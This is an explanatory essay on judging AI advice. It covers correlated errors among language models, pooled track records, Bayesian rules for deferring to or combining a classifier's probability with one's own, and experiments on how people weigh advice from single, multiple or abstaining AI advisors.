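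Agreement between copies of a model is especially misleading for someone who judges reliability by agreement, as the volunteers without feedback seem to have done. Two independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two copies agree on all of them, so a copy would seem to be the most reliable second opinion available, even though it adds no information.

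Copies of a chatbot can disagree because each reply involves some chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how consistently models repeat an answer to hard science questions. On the questions that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models got wrong in the same way, consistency averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. Two conversations with the same model will often match even when the answer is wrong, so asking again in a new chat is a weak check.

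### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A user could ask a model from another company instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such models are. They used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

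On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42% and chance was 13%. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. The models a careful user would consult are therefore also the least likely to give independent opinions. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

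Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models with people on these questions, but they cite research on creative tasks in which language models' responses were much more alike than people's.

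The 60% figure also matters less than it seems to, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. Suppose that two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and fail independently, so both are wrong on 4% of questions. If they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both fail, an agreed answer is right 96% of the time. Accuracy falls further, to about 91%, if both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%.

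*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The models also tended to share wrong answers that each gave consistently, so two models could both be highly consistent and still be wrong. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and one of the comparisons, based on 12 shared mistakes, wasn't statistically significant.

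A larger vote can't be relied on to solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of language models and found that those which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one. If 15 voters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 95% of the time. The lower result of 84.3% suggests either heavily shared errors or some very weak voters, and the 87% agreement on wrong options points to shared errors.

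Shared errors also affect people who never see the model's answer. A job applicant who applies to a second employer after a rejection is in effect asking for a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm chose its interviewees at random. Good judges would also agree about weak applicants, so not all of that 20% is error. But an applicant misjudged by one model can't count on a different model to correct the mistake.

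### How people use advice from several AIs

Whether people allow for shared errors is a separate question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied 348 people in Japan, who each made 50 predictions with help from one, three or five AIs. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and each was right in exactly 70% of cases. A language model turned each tree's reasons into a short explanation.

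Advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one on two of the tasks. In the income task, people were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the typical participant was right 68% of the time with three and 64% with one. In the reoffending task, the number of advisors made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

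People who had first given a different answer from a panel of three AIs were much more likely to switch when the panel was unanimous. In the income task, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 84% of the time, and to a split panel's majority answer 44% of the time. This helped when the panel was right. But when the panel was wrong and the participant's first answer was right, participants kept their answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. The same pattern appeared in the other two tasks. Overall, people who had disagreed with the panel were only slightly more accurate after unanimous advice than after split advice in the income task (57% versus 51%), and not reliably more accurate in the other two.

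With five AIs, a 4–1 split still improved people's accuracy but a 3–2 split didn't, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the nearly even vote confused people. The AIs were decision trees that gave no confidence figures, so participants seem to have treated the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. This would be reasonable for independent advisors, since three who are each right 70% of the time are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. But the trees had learned from random samples of the same 500 cases, and participants couldn't tell from a unanimous vote whether the trees were independent. The study had no panels of human advisors, so it can't show whether people discount shared errors more readily among humans. Language models probably share more errors than their separate names and company logos suggest, which makes it easier to mistake their agreement for independent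 evidence.

### One record for many users

Copies of a model are identical, so a second copy is useless as a second opinion, but every checked answer from one copy is evidence about all the others, and users can pool their experience. The standard error of an observed success rate p after n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is about 5.7 percentage points after 50 cases and 0.4 after 10,000. A client who has seen 40 of a consultant's 50 recommendations succeed knows only that the true rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. If 1,000 users each check ten of a model's answers and find 80% correct overall, together they can place its accuracy between about 79% and 81%.

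Pooling track records works less well for human advisors than for models. The combined records of 200 surgeons give a precise average, but the surgeon about to operate may be much better or worse than that. People using the same version of a model are, in effect, all consulting the same advisor.

A pooled record can still look more precise than it is. If the 10,000 checks consist of 200 questions, each asked by 50 people, and the model answers each question the same way every time, there are only 200 independent cases. The standard error is then 2.8 points, not 0.4. Users may also report a model's mistakes more often than its successes. And a record that mixes cooking with drug doses may misstate the model's accuracy on both, like the hospital's combined figure for adults and children.

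Pooling also helps with updates. If 1,000 users each checked ten answers in the first week after a release, together they would have a record of the new version precise to half a percentage point before any of them had learned much alone. But someone has to collect the results. Chatbot users mostly work in separate conversations, and the company that runs the chatbot is best placed to gather outcomes but may not want to publish them.

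### Do people blame one AI for another's mistakes?

People seem to generalise from one AI to different ones more readily than from one person to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) gave people news stories about a mistake in public services, such as a wrongful cut to a disabled woman's home care hours in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in another state was to get it wrong.

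In that experiment, the average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The gap was similar among a representative sample of Americans who read a story about social security payments (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology, who read one about fraud detection (5.30 against 4.78). None of the three experiments included a comparison group that read about no mistake, so participants may just have expected more errors from algorithms already.

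In a further experiment, all 502 participants were told that 35 to 40% of such calculations were wrong, which reduced this worry. The gap remained (5.44 against 4.77). Participants also thought that algorithms doing this kind of work were more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46), and this perceived similarity accounted statistically for most of the gap. How much people knew about AI made no difference. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when participants read that the algorithms had little in common.

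Longoni and colleagues regard generalising from one system to another as a mistake, because government agencies build or buy their systems separately. For language models, it is partly justified. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers, so someone who catches one chatbot making a confident error about a point of law has some reason to doubt another chatbot's answer to the same question.

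The same evidence gives much less reason to apply a confidence correction learned from one model to another. Two models can make the same mistake while one reports 95% confidence and the other 60%, and the models Sun and colleagues tested varied widely in how overconfident they were. Longoni and colleagues' participants saw no confidence figures, so their ratings don't show whether people separate a model's errors from its confidence when judging other models. If people see AI systems as a uniform group, someone whose old chatbot was overconfident will probably discount the next one's confidence too, even if its developer has since calibrated it.

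## When should a person adopt a machine's probability as their own?

Someone who discounts every chatbot because an earlier one was overconfident will sometimes ignore a good estimate. Probability theory gives a condition under which a person should adopt a machine's probability outright, and a way to work out how much to adjust their own probability when the condition fails.

### The condition for full deference

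Suppose that a classifier gives a patient's X-ray a score of 0.8 for pneumonia. The doctor should adopt 80% as her own probability if, for x = 0.8,

P(pneumonia | score = x, everything else she knows) = x

The vertical bar means "given". The chance of pneumonia must still be 80% after the doctor accounts for both the score and everything else she knows about the patient, the hospital and the classifier.

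Philosophers use similar formulas to define expertise. Evnine (2019), in *Containing Multitudes*, proposes that A takes B to be an expert on a claim if, supposing that B believes it to degree r, A believes it to degree r too. This definition describes A's attitude, which people can take towards a bad advisor. Whether they should take it depends on what makes the advisor worth following.

An advisor may have more information than the advisee, or may be better at working out what the information implies. Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind a database expert and the second an analyst expert. The difference matters when the advisee knows something the advisor doesn't, because each such fact shrinks a database expert's advantage, while an analyst expert would still reason better if they had the fact too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an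 advisor who deserves complete deference a "guru". Roughly, the advisee should believe what they expect the guru would believe after learning the advisee's extra evidence.

A classifier that reads the same X-ray as the doctor has no extra facts about the patient, so any advantage it has must come from analyzing the image better. But Elga's rule is hard to apply to it. The doctor can phone a radiologist and say that the blood test came back negative, but a classifier that accepts only images can't use that result, so she has to adjust its probability herself. A chatbot will accept the result, but its new percentage may not have moved by the right amount.

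### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose that the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this hospital and that 100 patients score 0.8. The doctor also has a blood test that comes out positive for 90% of those who have pneumonia and 30% of those who don't:

| Blood test | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Negative | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 80% |

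The score is right on average, but 80% is the wrong probability for every patient whose blood test the doctor has seen. Calibration requires only that 80% of the patients who score 80% have the disease. For the doctor to adopt the score as her own probability, the chance of disease must still be 80% given everything else she knows, including the blood test. Better calibration can't fix this, just as it couldn't for the children whose X-rays scored 0.8.

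A person is right to defer fully to a calibrated score if they have no relevant information to add. This is more often true of a layperson than of a specialist, but it is also true of a specialist whose relevant facts the classifier has already used. If the classifier's input had included the blood test, a doctor who adjusted for a positive result would count the same evidence twice and go from 92% to 97%.

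Copying all of an expert's probabilities can also lead to contradiction. Suppose a patient is certain that her doctor is the best judge of her case, but the doctor puts the chance of this at only 80%. If she adopts all the doctor's probabilities, she has to adopt that one too, and she is no longer certain. One way to avoid this is to say that a person defers to an expert if they would rather act on the expert's probabilities than on their own. If a hospital's doctors treat every patient whose chance of pneumonia they put above 75%, the hospital can test whether to act on a machine's scores instead by counting how many treatment decisions would have been right using the scores and using the doctors' estimates.

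### Combining two probabilities

An advisee with evidence of her own should usually end up somewhere other than the advisor's figure. The simplest case assumes equal priors and independent evidence. Equal priors means that both would have said 50% before they saw anything. Independent evidence means that, among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, what one of them saw doesn't help to predict what the other saw. Suppose that the doctor's examination leaves her at 40% and that an advisor who has seen only the X-ray says 80%. Their odds multiply:

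(0.4/0.6) × (0.8/0.2) = 2.67

Odds of 2.67 to 1 are a probability of 73%. The doctor ends up below 80% because her own evidence points mildly the other way.

The combined probability depends heavily on the starting rate. If the doctor and the advisor had both started from a pneumonia rate of 10%, their estimates of 40% and 80% would both be large increases. The doctor's evidence would have multiplied the starting odds of 1/9 by 6, and the advisor's would have multiplied them by 36. Together they would give odds of 24 to 1, or 96%. A reader who sees only "80%" can't tell what rate the advisor started from.

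Giving an advisor partial weight is easier with log-odds, because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. If both start from 50%, the rule is

final log-odds = own log-odds + b + w × advisor's log-odds

This is the doctor's own view plus a Platt-scaled version of the advisor's. The doctor's 40% has log-odds of −0.41 and the advisor's 80% has log-odds of 1.39. With b = 0, the results are:

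| Weight w | Final log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 0 | −0.41 | 40% |

This w differs from the weight on advice that experimenters measure. Moving from 40% to 73% covers 33 of the 40 points between the doctor's estimate and the advisor's, so the weight on advice is about 0.82. Stopping at 57% gives a weight of 0.43.

Bias affects both b and w. If an advisor overrates the chance of pneumonia in every patient, b should be negative. If the advisor exaggerates in both directions, so that "95%" answers, whether yes or no, are right 80% of the time, w should be about 0.47, which shrinks log-odds of 2.94 (95%) to 1.39 (80%).

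**Sensitivity**, or how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also affects w. If it doesn't separate them at all, w should be 0, but the answer itself may still be useful evidence. Suppose a chatbot is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions whatever confidence it states. The user should count each answer as 70% evidence, with b = 0.85 in the direction of the answer. If she starts at 40% and the chatbot answers yes, she should end up at 61%, whether it stated 80% or 99%.

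**Shared evidence** lowers w because the advisee's own estimate already includes part of the advisor's case. If half of the advisor's log-odds come from facts the doctor has also used, only the other half should move her, which takes her to 57%. If both have seen exactly the same evidence, she has nothing to add to her estimate and only needs to judge who has read the evidence better. A doctor who has seen only the X-ray, and knows the classifier reads X-rays better than she does, should drop her 40% and adopt 80%. If the advisor is exactly as good as the advisee, Elga would give both conclusions the same weight. The simplest way to do that is to average them, which gives 60%.

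Someone who doubts an advisor should move the advisor's figure towards the starting point. Suppose the doctor thinks the advisor's 80% is equally likely to be sound or worthless, meaning no more informative than 50%. She should read it as about 65%, halfway between the two, and end up at 55%. If she has the same doubt about her own examination but not about the advisor, she should read her 40% as 45% and end up at 77%. The more she doubts herself, the closer she comes to full deference, and if her own view is worthless, she ends up at 80%.

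### The same 80% from four sources

Suppose that the advisee's own evidence again puts the chance at 40%, that it is independent of the advisor's, and that both started from 50%. The readings below are illustrative:

| Source of the 80% | How the advisee should read it | Where the advisee ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier tested in the same hospital | 80% | 73% |
| The same classifier after an update | 76% | 68% |
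| Chatbot with no record | Anything from 50% to 80% | 40% to 73% |
| Colleague whose 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time | 70% | 61% |

The doctor can read the tested classifier's score as a probability for an ordinary patient. Whether she should settle on 73% or 80% depends on how much of her own 40% comes from the examination and how much from her reading of the X-ray, which may be hard for her to judge. The hospital can estimate the right figure by counting how many patients had pneumonia among those to whom the classifier gave 0.8 and the doctor about 40%. If 37 out of 50 did, the estimate is 74%, with a standard error of 6 points. This count tests the deference condition more directly than a calibration check does, because it takes into account the doctor's own opinion, which is part of what she knows.

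Suppose that after an update, the doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of pneumonia, and a 20% chance that it now means 60%. She should read the new 0.8 as 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. The hospital can quickly remove much of this doubt by running its old X-rays through the new version and counting again how many patients with each score turned out to have pneumonia. It can't do the same with a colleague, who couldn't judge the same patients afresh. The check would mislead the hospital if the maker had trained the new version on those X-rays.

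When a chatbot with no track record says 80%, the user has neither b nor w. Its confidence also lacks the information that a consultant's "I'm sure" can carry, because the chatbot has nothing at stake, and a second copy that agrees adds almost no evidence. Published tests of the same version on similar questions can narrow the range of plausible values, but language models' confidence has been informative on some kinds of question and badly wrong on others. A user who doesn't know which kind of question she is asking has little reason to move far from 40%.

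Machine advice can strongly influence even people who have no opinion of their own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text, and the model they used was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

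In another experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the share correct with the chatbot rose to 17%, still well below the 33% for those without it. With these incentives, participants also consulted the chatbot slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

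The questions were designed to defeat the model, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. The newer models tested were often right on the same questions, though all of them failed the hardest ones. The experiments varied access to the chatbot's answers rather than its stated confidence. Participants may also have had decent experiences with chatbots on other subjects, which gave them some track record to go on. But the experiments do show that having no track record on this kind of question didn't make people cautious.

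A person can often estimate b and w for a colleague from memory. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on their last maths test. Anna had thought she got everything right, and Emma had guessed 60%. Now Anna is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% sure. Correcting each for her earlier error gives Anna about 60% and Emma about 80%, so Emma is the better one to ask. Stanciu and Fiser call the corrected figure "recalibrated confidence".

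Stanciu and Fiser then tested whether people make this correction. Sixty participants watched two fictitious players guess, over 120 rounds, which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. The players showed their confidence on a slider, and participants saw the right answer after each round. Participants then placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures, using only the two players' conflicting answers and confidence. The researchers predicted that participants would follow the player with the higher recalibrated confidence, but the data didn't support this. Calibration did make some difference, since the more confident player had more influence only if also calibrated.

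Participants based their own confidence in a bet on the player they had sided with and ignored the one who disagreed. This is a mistake because both players' confidence affects the odds. If one player is 80% sure of the left picture and an equally reliable player is 70% sure of the right one, the odds on the left are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. A participant who ignores the dissenter will feel 80% sure.

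A record of past disagreements can replace much of this arithmetic. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, sets out Elga's rule before criticising two of its consequences. Under this rule, when you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, you should give yourself the same chance of being right as you would have given before thinking the question through, supposing that the two of you were going to disagree. If a manager and an analyst have disagreed about 20 yes-or-no forecasts and the analyst was right about 13, the manager should put her own chance of being right at about 35% the next time they disagree. The same method works for a doctor and a classifier, and a computer can keep the count.

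### How close do people come?

The moving-dots experiments by Zonca and colleagues offer the best measurement of how people weigh advice, because their Bayesian model calculates how much weight each piece of advice deserved. The advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants (45% against 46%), so the sensible weight on their advice was about 0.5. Participants gave it 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, where they knew each adviser's properties in advance.

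Participants in the first experiment favoured their own answers even though they guessed that they had been right 55% of the time and the advisers 56%, so low regard for the advisers doesn't explain the preference. They also responded too weakly to real differences in accuracy. The paper's estimates imply that an adviser who was 20 points more accurate than the participant should have gained about 0.17 in weight but gained only about 0.06. Participants gave the advisers' average confidence more influence than the model justified, and made too little use of an adviser's confidence on each trial. They underused their own confidence too, but by only about a seventh as much.

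In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. With the most accurate adviser, participants gained 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying every answer. The Bayesian model finished 6 points above the adviser, because it also used what the participant had seen. Across all seven advisers, participants captured roughly two thirds of the improvement that the model showed to be possible. (The paper puts the unrealised gains at 13% on average, apparently on a different measure.)

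Average gains hide large differences between people. The third of participants whose use of advice came closest to the model's gained 13 points. The third furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the least accurate one. Participants whose own confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones also used advice better. This makes sense, since someone who can't tell her good judgements from her guesses doesn't know when to keep her own answer.

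All the advisers were openly artificial, so the results don't show whether people would have weighted a person's advice any better. Zonca and colleagues' participants had just seen the dots and underused advisers whose record they knew, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, asked about film details, often had no idea of the answer and accepted one from a chatbot with no record on such questions. People seem to decide how far to defer largely by how sure they are themselves, but the right decision also depends on how reliable the adviser is.

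### Do people make better use of a machine that abstains?

A machine can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, which should make its remaining answers more useful. The assistant in the earlier example is right on 57 of its 60 more confident answers and 24 of its 40 less confident ones. A user who sees all 100 answers without confidence figures should treat the assistant as 81% reliable. If she gave an answer a 40% chance before the assistant chose it, she should then raise that to 74%. If the assistant gives only its 60 more confident answers, she should treat it as 95% reliable and raise the same 40% to 93%.

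*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI's advice more when it sometimes declines to give any. In a preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise each choice after hearing from an AI. For about half of them, the AI advised every time. The others were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw the message "No advice available." Nobody found out which choices were right. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended something other than the participant's first choice.

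The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, people who had seen the AI abstain accepted 53% of its recommendations on those last decisions, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, people who had seen it abstain accepted slightly fewer (68% against 73%), a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention didn't depend on how accurate people's own first choices were, so how expert people thought they were seems to have mattered more than their actual expertise.

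Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of advice rather than persuaded more of them to accept it. When their first choice was poor, self-rated experts in both groups initially accepted the AI's advice about 60% of the time. After the AI began abstaining for one group, that group's rate was 67%, while the rate among experts who kept getting advice fell to 41%. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires experts because they must weigh each recommendation against their own opinion. The experts who saw abstentions reported less mental effort, but in the paper's own analysis the lower effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference.

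To isolate people's reaction to abstentions, the researchers made the AI abstain at random and give only sound advice in both groups. The abstentions therefore carried no information and the remaining advice was no better, so a user who knew this would have had no reason to follow it more. If the experts had taken abstention as a sign that the AI was selective, one would expect them to become more confident in its recommendations, but their confidence did not noticeably rise. The experiment shows that abstaining can keep confident users taking the AI's advice, but it leaves open whether people would raise their weight from 74% to 93% when the abstentions removed the worst answers.

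Users would also need to know why an advisor stays silent. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes an advisor that withholds advice when giving it isn't worth the expert's time, based on how likely the expert is to be right already, how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts them, and how much time and effort they would spend considering it. In tests on real data with simulated experts, this advisor added more value than one that always advises. But it can stay silent even when its prediction is 95% likely to be right, because the expert would reject the advice. A doctor who took that silence to mean that the X-ray was ambiguous would lower her confidence for no reason.
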